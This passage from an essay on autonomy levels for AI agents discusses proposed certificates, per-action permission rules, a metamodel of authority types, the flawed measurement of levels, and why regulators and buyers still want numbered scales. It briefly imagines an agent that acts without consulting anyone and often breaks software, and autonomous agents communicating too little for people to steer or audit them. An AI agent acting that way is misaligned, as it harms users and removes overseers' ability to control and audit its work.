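The scale handles context better. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue developers "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, tools and working environment. If the developer gave the coding agent a new tool for changing databases, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

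A programmer may ask the same agent, with the same tools, to correct a spelling mistake and then to rewrite the code that charges customers' cards. A certificate for level 4 would permit the same freedom in both jobs. Within one job, the agent might also write tests without asking, consult the programmer about the design and wait for permission to delete a file. A rule for each type of action, like those in Magentic-UI, would fit such work better than a single level for the agent.

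*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) partly addresses the critique of autonomy levels by basing its levels on separate kinds of authority, including who carries out a task, who breaks it into parts and who starts it. A team could use these distinctions to let an agent split up a job but not start new ones. The paper then combines them into five levels, AL0 to AL4, and matches each to a range on the Sheridan-Verplank scale. An agent with an unusual mixture of permissions would still be hard to assign to a level.

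The way Feng and colleagues would measure a level poses a further difficulty. The tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent's success rate passes a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a coding agent that fixes 60% of bugs alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice would count as level 3.

This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to the design choice in their definition. An agent that never consults anyone and often breaks the software would need a lot of help to reach 80%, so it would get a low autonomy level even though it acts with complete freedom. On Bradshaw and colleagues' chart, it would fall in the corner marked "over-trust". The tester would also have to record whether the agent asks for the help it needs.

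### Why people still want levels

Regulators need a point at which stricter rules begin, and a numbered scale provides one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice, and adopts Feng and colleagues' scale to decide how strictly an organisation should control its agents. An official could write a rule for every agent at level 4 or above much more easily than one that refers to several hundred coloured cells in an interdependence table.

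Buyers want requirements they can check. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a robot can switch between levels of automation, but cannot easily confirm that its designer understood the interdependencies within the team. MITRE's "shall" statements responded to this problem, although many of them, such as the one about anticipating teammates, would still be hard to test.

Developers can also use autonomy levels when combining and testing agents. Feng and colleagues point out that agents from different companies may have to work together. If every agent in a group were at level 1, they would all wait for instructions, and if all were at level 5, they might communicate so little that people could hardly steer or audit them. A stated level could also help developers decide what to focus on in testing, such as long-term planning in a level 4 agent or when a level 2 or 3 agent asks for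 feedback.

Alternatives to autonomy levels have been harder to adopt. In *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that forty years of design guidance from cognitive systems engineering and related fields has not had a large-scale impact. They propose ten requirements for machines in joint activity, to complement the short lists of rules that designers already use to make software easy to operate.

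Levels also give people from different professions a common vocabulary, and van Tuijn and colleagues propose combining them with team design patterns for this purpose. But the vocabulary is shared only if everyone uses the same scale. *Defining AI Agents* shows that level 3 on a scale based on the agent's role means that the AI and the person collaborate as equals, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it means that the agent leads and the user advises.
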